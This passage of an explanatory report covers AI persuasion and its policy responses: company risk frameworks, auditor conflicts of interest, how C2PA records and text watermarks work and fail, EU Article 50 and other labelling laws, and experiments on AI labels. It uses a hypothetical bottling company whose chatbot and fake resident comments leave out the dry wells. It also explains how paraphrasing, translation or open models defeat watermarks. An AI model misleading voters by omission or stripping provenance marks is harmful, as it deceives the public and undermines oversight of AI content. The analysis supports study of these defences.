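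Each company designed its own test and used its own model as the grader. The tests don't check whether the answers are true, so two equally inaccurate essays could count as even-handed. The bottling company's bot could write equally polished essays for and against the cap and leave the dry wells out of both. The groundwater dispute is also between the bottling company and its neighbours, and may not divide voters by party. Above all, a good result for a company's own assistant is weak evidence about a bot whose operator has told it to take a side.

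### Company rules on persuasion

AI companies have mostly treated persuasion as a possible large-scale danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, originally tracked persuasion along with risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would handle it through its rules for models and users, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. OpenAI can still test how persuasive its models are, but the framework no longer makes those tests part of release decisions.

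Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues belong to the same line of work.

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are mandatory, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can fine providers from August 2026. The EU's rules therefore have more force than a policy that a company can rewrite, as OpenAI did.

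All these rules concern harm on a scale far beyond a county vote. None of them sets a maximum rate of false claims, so a company could follow them all without learning how often its model is wrong.

### Who could certify

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Can test every version before release | Chooses what to test and publish |
| An auditor the company pays | Can get access to private systems and records | May lose the client after a bad report |
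| A regulator | Can demand access and impose penalties | May favour answers the government likes |
| A public-interest tester | Chooses its own questions and publishes the results | Usually sees only the public product |

Outside auditors are about to become more common. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that leading AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

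Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law resembles California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

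Neither the accord nor the Illinois law appears to require an auditor to check whether a model's answers are true. A developer could promise a certain level of accuracy in its safety plan, which the auditor could then check, but it has little reason to make that promise. The accord and the law also apply to model developers. The bottling company only writes a system prompt for another company's model, so no auditor would examine its bot.

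#### When the audited company pays

According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that auditors should not be embedded in the companies they check. Using a separate firm removes only part of the conflict of interest. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire another firm next year, an auditor who reports an embarrassing number of false claims may lose the work.

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80%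 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a regulator or an independent body could assign the auditors. Rechecking should be easier than in Gujarat, because smoke disperses but an auditor can store a chatbot's answers. A second team could recheck 300 random claims from those the auditor had marked as true. If it found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the claims marked as true were false.

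## How do companies mark AI output, and how reliable are the marks?

Several of the largest AI companies now mark their chatbots' answers as machine-made, but no company certifies that the answers are true. The EU AI Act has required such marks since 2 August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to apply them. Companies mainly attach a signed record to images and other files, and watermark text by steering the choice of words.

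### Signed records in files

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record is a small note inside a file, listing the software that made or edited the file. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the standard, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

Suppose the bottling company in the groundwater example generates a picture of a full reservoir for a leaflet. The record works like this:

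1. The image generator computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. It writes a note containing the hash, its own name and a statement that AI made the picture.
3. It signs the note with a private key, a secret number that only the generator's owner has, and attaches the note to the file.
4. A reader's software checks the signature with a matching public key and computes the hash again. If anyone has changed the picture or the note since then, the check fails.

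An editing program that supports C2PA adds its own signed note, which refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history. The signature usually belongs to the company behind the software or camera, not to the person using it. The signed history would expose the reservoir picture if the leaflet presented it as a photograph. But the bottling company could instead use a real photograph of a full reservoir in another county, which would pass every check and still mislead readers about their own water supply.

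Removing a record is much easier than forging one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that a screenshot, a re-save or a change of format can strip it from the file. Many ordinary files also have no record, so a missing one is not evidence of a fake. Signed records would have done little against the fake recording of a water company employee in Bolivia, since nobody expects a leaked recording to have one.

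OpenAI has attached C2PA records to generated images since 2024. In May 2026 it also began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The watermark is in the image itself, so it may remain if the C2PA record is lost.

Records can also reveal too much. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. She hasn't used AI, but her production software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If those details end up in the record, they could identify her.

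Plain text has no place for such a note. A PDF can carry one, but when someone pastes a chatbot's answer into an email, only the letters, spaces and punctuation carry over, so a mark has to be in the words themselves to survive copying.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. For example, a model that has written "The water table has" might be equally likely to continue with "fallen" or "dropped". In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) proposed changing these probabilities slightly.

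1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The division looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The program raises the scores of the favoured tokens a little. If "dropped" is one of them and "fallen" isn't, the chance of "dropped" might rise from 50% to 65%.
3. The model draws a token.
4. The program makes a new division for the next token, so it doesn't favour the same words throughout.

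The detector has the same key. It recreates the division at each position and counts how many tokens came from the favoured half.

In a 200-token text without the watermark, about 100 tokens should be favoured ones by chance. The number varies from text to text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The detector subtracts 100 from its count of favoured tokens and divides the result by 7.1 to get a z-score. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than two unmarked texts in 100,000 would score that high, so the detector reports a watermark. A count of 110 gives a z-score of about 1.4. Around 9% of unmarked texts would score at least that high, so the detector does not report a watermark, even if the text has one.

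Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold for flagging a text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a z-score above 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A lower threshold catches more marked texts but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, 117 favoured tokens out of 200 are enough to flag a text.

How reliably a watermark can be detected depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose a watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 60%, and the detector has a false positive rate of about 1%.

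| Length of text | Favoured tokens needed for a flag | Average in a marked text | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 34 | 30 | 16% |
| 200 tokens | 117 | 120 | 69% |
| 400 tokens | 224 | 240 | 95% |

Doubling the length of a text doubles the excess of favoured tokens but increases the random variation by only about 40%, so the mark is easier to detect in longer texts. A 40-word comment from one of the company's fake residents would therefore usually escape detection. If an investigator suspected that one persona had written eight such comments, scoring them together should work about as well as scoring a single text of 400 tokens.

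The watermark also works only where the model could have chosen different words. In Anthropic's example, the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, only one word can correctly follow "Principia", and a watermark that changed it would introduce an error. The same applies to the number of people the bottling plant employs. Computer code, mathematics and short factual answers therefore carry weak marks. A persuasive message full of names and figures might be somewhat harder to detect than a vague one of the same length.

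### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

A watermark that raises the scores of certain words slightly changes how a model writes. The watermarks in Claude and Gemini avoid this by keeping the model's probabilities and changing only the source of the random numbers used to choose each word.

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 article by the French AI company Mistral about its own watermark, explains the idea with coin tosses. Instead of tossing a coin, someone uses a secret number to calculate a list of heads and tails. The list looks random to everyone else, but anyone who knows the number can reproduce it. The probability that 12 tosses of a real coin would match the list is 1 in 4,096.

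SynthID-Text, Google's method, does this with a tournament. At each step it draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities, perhaps "fallen", "dropped", "fallen" and "sunk". It scores each candidate using the key and the preceding words, and the higher-scoring candidate wins each match until one is left. The detector recomputes the scores of the words in a text and averages them. The average tends to be higher if the text has the watermark. Length and freedom of choice affect this average much as they affect the count of favoured words.

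With this method, the same key settles the same choices, so a model that answers a question many times may repeat itself more than it otherwise would. OpenAI designed its watermark, textGrain, to control this. Xiang Li, first author on the textGrain technical report, explained how in an interview with China Science Daily (Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. Any single key leaves a detectable tendency, but the model can still choose either word.

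OpenAI limits how much the key can influence the model's choices. This leaves less evidence for the detector, a problem that *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) discusses.

#### Does the mark make the writing worse?

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, thousands of people discussed it online. Many objected that it would spoil Claude's writing and especially its code, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool meant to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although there was no published evidence that it worked.

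Nemecek and colleagues applied the published version of SynthID-Text to two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They couldn't test Claude because outsiders can't switch off its watermark for comparison. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it. The watermarked answers differed from the unwatermarked ones about as much as the unwatermarked ones differed from each other. When a third model compared the answers in pairs, it usually rated them as tied.

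On 364 programming problems, the watermark made no clear difference to Gemma's share of correct programs, but it slightly lowered Llama's, from 63.8% to 60.7%.

The results suggest that the complaints about quality were mostly wrong about the watermarking method. They don't establish whether it affects the quality of Claude's answers, because Anthropic hasn't said how strongly it applies the watermark. Anthropic reports no effect in its own tests. Google compared nearly 20 million live Gemini answers and found no difference in how users rated them, but nobody outside Google has been able to check that either.

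### Who marks text, and who can check it

| Company | Watermark | Text that carries it | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, on application; some business customers |
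| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere only if a business customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no reliable way yet to limit it to Europe, and users can't turn it off. Claude models released since August have had the mark from launch. Anthropic has since added it to many older models, though some of these may not carry it reliably at certain settings. Claude models also produce marked text when other companies use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the bottling company built its bot on a current Claude model, the bot's answers would carry the mark.

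OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on 5 October 2026 and planned to roll it out in Europe over the following few weeks. Businesses that build on its models can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

Files are easier to check than text. Anthropic has a free tool that checks files for its signed records, and OpenAI has public tools for images and audio. The resident who received the groundwater answer cannot check the text for a mark herself, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Her local newspaper could apply to Anthropic, but OpenAI might not count it as an expert organisation.

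The companies restrict access for two main reasons. OpenAI cites the risk of errors, which people without training might mistake for proof. Li adds that unlimited access would help anyone trying to remove a mark, because they could keep checking whether they had succeeded. But if a closed detector wrongly flags someone, that person can challenge the result only through the company that produced it.

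As an alternative to secrecy, researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but nobody can forge with that key. Nemecek and colleagues also propose giving accredited outsiders access to a detector's scores and having independent auditors examine how companies manage their keys.

Each company's detector recognises only its own mark, so a newspaper with access to every detector would have to run them one by one, and the false alarms would add up. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, about 3% of unmarked texts will be flagged by at least one detector.

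### How often detectors miss a mark

OpenAI tested textGrain with a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, lengths that Rijo puts at roughly 150 and 300 words. Detection was much worse for mathematics and other material that allows little choice of words.

Fan reports that in another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

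Changing a quarter of the words removes most of the evidence because each word choice also depends on the words before it. If it depended on the four preceding words, changing any of those four or the word itself would spoil the detector's score for that position. If a quarter of the words were changed at random, only about 24% of positions (0.75^5) would be intact. This illustrative calculation shows why detection can fall faster than the number of original words.

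Translation and thorough paraphrasing weaken text watermarks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Li expects textGrain to catch mainly people who copy and paste AI text unchanged.

Independent results for SynthID-Text were weaker. At a false positive rate of 1%, Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, the detector did little better than guessing. The tests used small open models and a simple detector that averages the scores, whereas Google's published software also includes a trained detector. The figures therefore don't reliably indicate how well Google can recognise Gemini's text, and they don't show that textGrain is twice as good as SynthID-Text.

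The companies' own comparisons don't settle which method is best. OpenAI wrote that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, including SynthID for text. Two months later, Mistral reported that its watermark beat both textGrain and SynthID. Its test compared the watermarks at roughly equal loss of variety between answers, and Mistral detected 91% to 95% of its marked 256-token answers with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. Nemecek and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed protocol for comparing watermarks.

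Another kind of detector looks for stylistic habits common in AI writing and needs no key. It can check text from models that don't add a watermark, but people can evade it by changing the style, and it may flag human writers whose prose is predictable. OpenAI withdrew its style detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares style and watermark detectors across six sizes of one open model. Style detectors did better on short texts, but watermark detectors held up better when the researchers altered individual words.

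### When a detector reports a mark

The share of flagged texts that carry a watermark depends partly on how many of the tested texts carry one, so a false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of flagged texts are watermarked.

Suppose the county clerk receives 1,000 written comments on the groundwater measure, each about 200 tokens long, and uses a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 comments carry the mark, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 of the other 900, so a flagged comment has about a 90% chance (80/89) of carrying the mark. If only 10 comments carry it, the detector flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990. The chance falls to about 45%, and a clerk who threw out every flagged comment would remove more unmarked comments than marked ones.

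The table repeats the calculation with other error rates from the tests above.

| Detector's performance | Flagged texts that are marked, if 1 text in 10 is | If 1 text in 100 is |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 200 tokens: 80% detected, 1% false positives | 90% | 45% |
| SynthID-Text in Nemecek and colleagues' test, 200 tokens: 39%, 1% | 81% | 28% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens, a quarter of the words changed: 17%, 1% | 65% | 15% |
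| Mistral, 256 tokens: 91% to 95%, 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

When marks are rare, reducing false positives helps more than detecting every marked text. Detecting every marked text would raise the 45% in the first row to only about 50%, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 89%.

These figures hold only if the detectors meet their targets outside the laboratory. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how its deployed detector was calibrated or how often it made errors in large-scale use. OpenAI warns that strong results under ideal conditions do not "guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

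OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but held it back, partly because even a low error rate would wrongly flag many texts when so many are checked. It also feared that the mark would be unfair to people writing in a second language, who may rely more on AI for help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected technology for detecting cheating to lead to false accusations (Willison, 2024). Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The European rules have since reduced that disadvantage by applying to rivals as well.

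Li advises treating a detected mark as a reason to look further, not as proof. The clerk might check whether several flagged comments make the same unusual claim or come from addresses that don't exist. Neither check depends on the detector being right about any single comment.

### What a mark doesn't show

A correct detection shows only that a company's model probably produced or processed some of the text. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that if public relations staff use Claude to tidy or translate a press release they drafted themselves, the result could carry an AI mark.

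Whether a detector can find a watermark depends on how many of the words the model chose. If Claude corrects only the spelling and punctuation of a long letter, there may be too few new words for a detector to find the watermark, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. Suppose a farmer whose well has run dry writes to the county in Spanish and has Claude translate the letter. The translation carries a full watermark, although the facts and the argument are the farmer's own. If a press officer at a bottling company types the false statement "No household well has run dry in years" without using a model, it carries no watermark.

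A clerk who trusted unmarked comments more than marked ones would get this case wrong. The watermark depends on how the words relate to a key, and the detector doesn't compare statements with the county's well records. Checking truth requires someone to look at the evidence, such as the certifiers and adjudicators that Evans and colleagues proposed.

A missing mark proves just as little, because the text may be too short, someone may have reworded it, or it may come from a model that adds no watermark. Willison made the last point in 2024, when a determined cheat could choose among several capable models that added none. The largest companies have since begun to mark text, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls how it selects words and can leave the watermark out, as a propagandist has good reason to do. OpenAI has limited default marking to the EU, so someone using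 ChatGPT in Moscow or Tehran wouldn't get marked text by default either.

The marks may therefore be most common on the work of people with nothing to hide. They still have some use against careless operators, such as a firm that pastes the same model's answers into hundreds of comments, but these are also the easiest to catch by other means.

The marks also don't show who asked for the text, so the resident couldn't use them to find out which of the three groundwater bots she had consulted. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation, and OpenAI's detector doesn't identify users either.

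An AI company could give each business customer a separate watermark key, then identify whose product wrote a text by checking which key matched. It could also use a watermark that carries a short message, such as an account number. Either method would be more useful to the resident than knowing only that a machine wrote the answer, because it could reveal that the bottling company was behind it.

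The same system could expose a whistleblower who used a chatbot to draft a complaint. A company might reduce that risk by giving each business that runs a public chatbot its own key and having all private users share one. But outsiders can't tell from the text how a company assigns its keys, so people would have to take its word, as they now take Anthropic's word that the mark doesn't identify anyone.

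## What disclosure does the law require, and do labels change minds?

Anthropic and OpenAI began to watermark text in 2026 largely because of Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The article also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and publishers to put visible labels on some AI content. California, China, India and New York have narrower rules. All these laws concern whether AI made something, but in experiments, knowing that it did has done little to make people harder to persuade.

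### What Article 50 requires

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system professionally. Someone who makes a fake video and posts it for fun is neither, so Article 50 doesn't require them to label it.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
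|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Cases where this is obvious |
| Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in images, audio, video and text, and make a detector available | Source code, very short outputs, standard editing |
| Deployer | Visibly label deepfakes | Obvious art and satire need only an unobtrusive notice |
| Deployer | Visibly label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text that someone has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |

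The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

A chatbot must tell users that they are talking to an AI by the start of the first conversation. The Commission doesn't accept a line in the terms and conditions, or a vague word such as "assistant", as notice. Providers of chatbots open to the general public can't normally claim that users will find it obvious they are talking to an AI. One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled. Its examples include financial and health advice, but not elections.

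The exception for standard editing covers spelling, grammar and, more surprisingly, translation. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to mark the letter about a dry well that the farmer has Claude translate, though the translation would still contain Anthropic's watermark.

The legal definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. The subject doesn't have to exist, as long as it plausibly could, and the maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A realistic generated picture of the county's reservoir full of water would probably count. So would a fake monologue like the James Talarico one, if a European campaign made it.

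#### The exception for reviewed text

The law requires labels only on text that a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read. Matters of public interest include local politics and environmental protection, so an AI-written article on the bottling company's website about the groundwater measure would normally need a label. But the company can avoid the label by having the article reviewed.

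This exception applies only if someone with relevant knowledge reviews the substance of the text, which must at least include fact-checking. A spell-check or a review by another AI system doesn't count. If AI rewrites the text after a person has approved it, the exception no longer applies. A person or organisation must also take legal responsibility for publishing it, and the Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find.

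Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that news organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Much professional journalism written with AI will therefore carry no label.

This exception works like a simple certificate of process, although no outsider has to verify the review before publication. It also doesn't require the article to be balanced. A company press officer could confirm the three facts that favour the plant, and the article could then appear without a label or any mention of the dry wells. But a small news site that posted a balanced AI summary without checking it would have to label it.

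#### Fines and enforcement

Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone can complain to the authorities, and most cases will go to national regulators. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office handles only systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

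### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but doesn't prescribe a method. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that supplies the detail, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises the Code's provisions for providers.

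The Code requires both a signed record and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and PDFs. Plain text needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) is exempt. The exemption is realistic, given how often detectors miss short passages, but it covers much of what political bots write. A texting bot's messages or a fake resident's 40-word comments could comply with the Code without carrying any mark.

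Providers must also offer a detector, generally free of charge, that doesn't keep what people submit. By 2 February 2027, signatories' watermark detectors must work with other companies' systems, through a standard interface, a public signpost in the content or a shared detection service. A newspaper, for example, would then not have to work out which company's detector to use.

For plain text, the Code and the guidelines are hard to reconcile. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code reserves detection of text watermarks for specialists because the method is less reliable. But the European Commission expects providers to make detection available to people who may encounter the content. The resident is one of those people, but she still can't check the answer she received.

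Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the law, but lawyers differ on how much. Wilson Sonsini writes that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance, while Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, regulators will mainly check whether signatories have kept to the Code. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

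The duties to identify chatbots and label content began on 2 August 2026 for everyone. New systems also had to mark their output from that date, while providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. Nobody has to go back and label older content, but a text written before August needs a label if someone publishes it later without review.

As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the marking section and 219 the labelling section, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed only the marking section. Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI had signed neither. The law still applies to them, and they may comply by other means.

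The signatories of the labelling section include advertising agencies, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania, but no recognisable political party.

### Rules in California, China, India and New York

| Law | Who must comply | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users; also large platforms, sites that host AI systems, and makers of recording devices | Images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation |
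| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post AI content | Images, audio, video and text | No separate fine; other laws apply |
| India's IT Rules | Online services that help people make or share synthetic content | Realistic images, audio and video | Loss of legal protection for what users post |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Whoever makes an advertisement | Invented human performers | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |

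California's law took effect in August 2026. It requires large providers to offer detection tools and attach provenance information to generated media. The definition of a provider includes companies whose systems generate text, but the duties don't extend to text, as TechInformed points out, so none of the three groundwater answers would need a mark. A separate Californian law from 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a vote or sale. A bot that discloses what it is doesn't violate that law.

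An amendment also requires large platforms to detect and show provenance information, and cameras to embed it by default, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. Compliance was uneven at first. Within weeks, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that required detection tools were missing. Lawmakers are already considering changes to several requirements.

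China's labelling measures came earlier. Four government agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect that September, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). They require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Rijo mentions images, audio and video, but the measures' definition of synthetic content also includes text. On paper, they therefore require more visible labelling than the EU does, though a provider may omit the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling.

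India's government first proposed that a label cover at least 10% of an image. The rules it adopted in February 2026 dropped that figure and require only that the label be prominent. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for users' posts, which could cost it far more than a fixed fine.

New York's law is the narrowest of the four. It requires disclosure when an advertisement for goods or services includes a realistic performer who doesn't exist, and only if the advertiser knows the performer is synthetic. A commercial for bottled water with an invented farmer would need a disclosure, but an ad against the groundwater measure with the same farmer probably wouldn't. Neither would a fake version of a real politician, because the law covers only performers who don't resemble an identifiable person.

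Labels can also be wrong when everyone acts in good faith. In 2024 Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on genuine photographs that people had retouched with AI tools. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is harder to dispute but gives viewers less information.

### What the three groundwater bots would have to disclose

If the county were in the EU, the neutral assistant, the campaign's bot and the company's bot would all have to tell the resident that they are AI. Answers of 200 tokens or more would also need a hidden watermark. The answers would not need a visible label, because only the resident can see them. The Commission gives almost the same example, a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

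Article 50 would not require any of the three to show her its system prompt or tell her which facts it left out, so their answers would look as alike as before.

The duties differ more between the forms a campaign can take than between an impartial source and a partisan one. Here is what the bottling company would have to do for four of its possible tactics:

| Tactic | EU, Article 50 | California's AI Transparency Act |
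|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its website | Notice that it is AI; hidden mark in longer answers | Nothing |
| Language agent that texts residents | Notice that it is AI and of whom it acts for; usually no mark, because the texts are short | Nothing |
| AI-written web article | Hidden mark; visible label unless someone has reviewed it and takes responsibility | Nothing |
| Generated video of a full reservoir | Hidden mark and visible label | Hidden record, if the video generator is large enough |

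The disclosure in the second row is the most useful to the resident. According to the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent must disclose both that it is artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If the company's agent texted her about the measure, it would have to name the company. Like the duty to name a bot's backers discussed earlier, this requirement fails if the company acts through a front group.

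The legal basis for the duty to name the principal is also uncertain. The law itself, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and a court could decide that the Commission had read too much into the Act. It is also unclear when a chatbot becomes an agent. The Commission's examples of what agents do include managing correspondence and making purchases, so a bot that only answers questions on a website may not qualify.

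The hidden mark probably won't identify the content's creator. The Commission writes that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that information about the creator should not be processed for this purpose. It bases this on data protection law, which protects people rather than companies. A watermark that identified a business customer might therefore be lawful, but the guidelines don't encourage AI companies to develop one.

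A shopper has more protection here than a voter. According to the guidelines, EU consumer law already prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. If the filter company's bot hid that its filter doesn't remove lead, a regulator could act on the omission itself. A ballot measure isn't a product, so this rule wouldn't help a resident whose chatbot hid the dry wells.

### Whether an AI label weakens an argument

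The notices and labels in these laws are meant to help people decide how far to trust what they read. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a plain label in a survey experiment. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

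The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Similarly, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a model's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human.

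A label can matter more when there is no argument to judge. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Much of the scepticism came from people assuming that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

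These results are compatible because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas a longer message gives them reasons they can assess. A plain AI label therefore seems able to reduce trust in a bare claim without making a developed argument much less persuasive. The company's answer about groundwater is an argument, so the label would probably do little to protect the resident.

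#### Warnings about whose side the chatbot is on

A different kind of warning did reduce persuasion in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the experiment on economic misconceptions mentioned earlier. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. First, the researchers showed each participant one of four messages, chosen at random.

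| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may be biased, despite efforts to prevent it | About 1.17 | None detectable |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with evidence that OpenAI's chief executive favours the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

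The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned their misconception completely, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

The researchers told all participants that they would be talking to ChatGPT, so even the group with no warning had the information in a chatbot notice. That group changed its views the most. The general caution about bias, which is closer to the small print under many chatbots, made no detectable difference. The estimate is imprecise, so the caution could have reduced the change in views by up to about a sixth, but not by as much as the strongest warning did. Being told that the chatbot favoured the other side clearly made a difference.

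People who saw the strongest warning wrote more than the control group and argued back more. Arguing back would be a good response to the bottling company's bot, but in this experiment it helped people keep their misconceptions. The researchers also tailored the warnings by party, telling Republicans about the chief executive's donations to Democrats and telling Democrats about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. Both facts are true, but each group was told only the one that made ChatGPT look like an opponent. A rival campaign could use the same method to discredit a neutral assistant.

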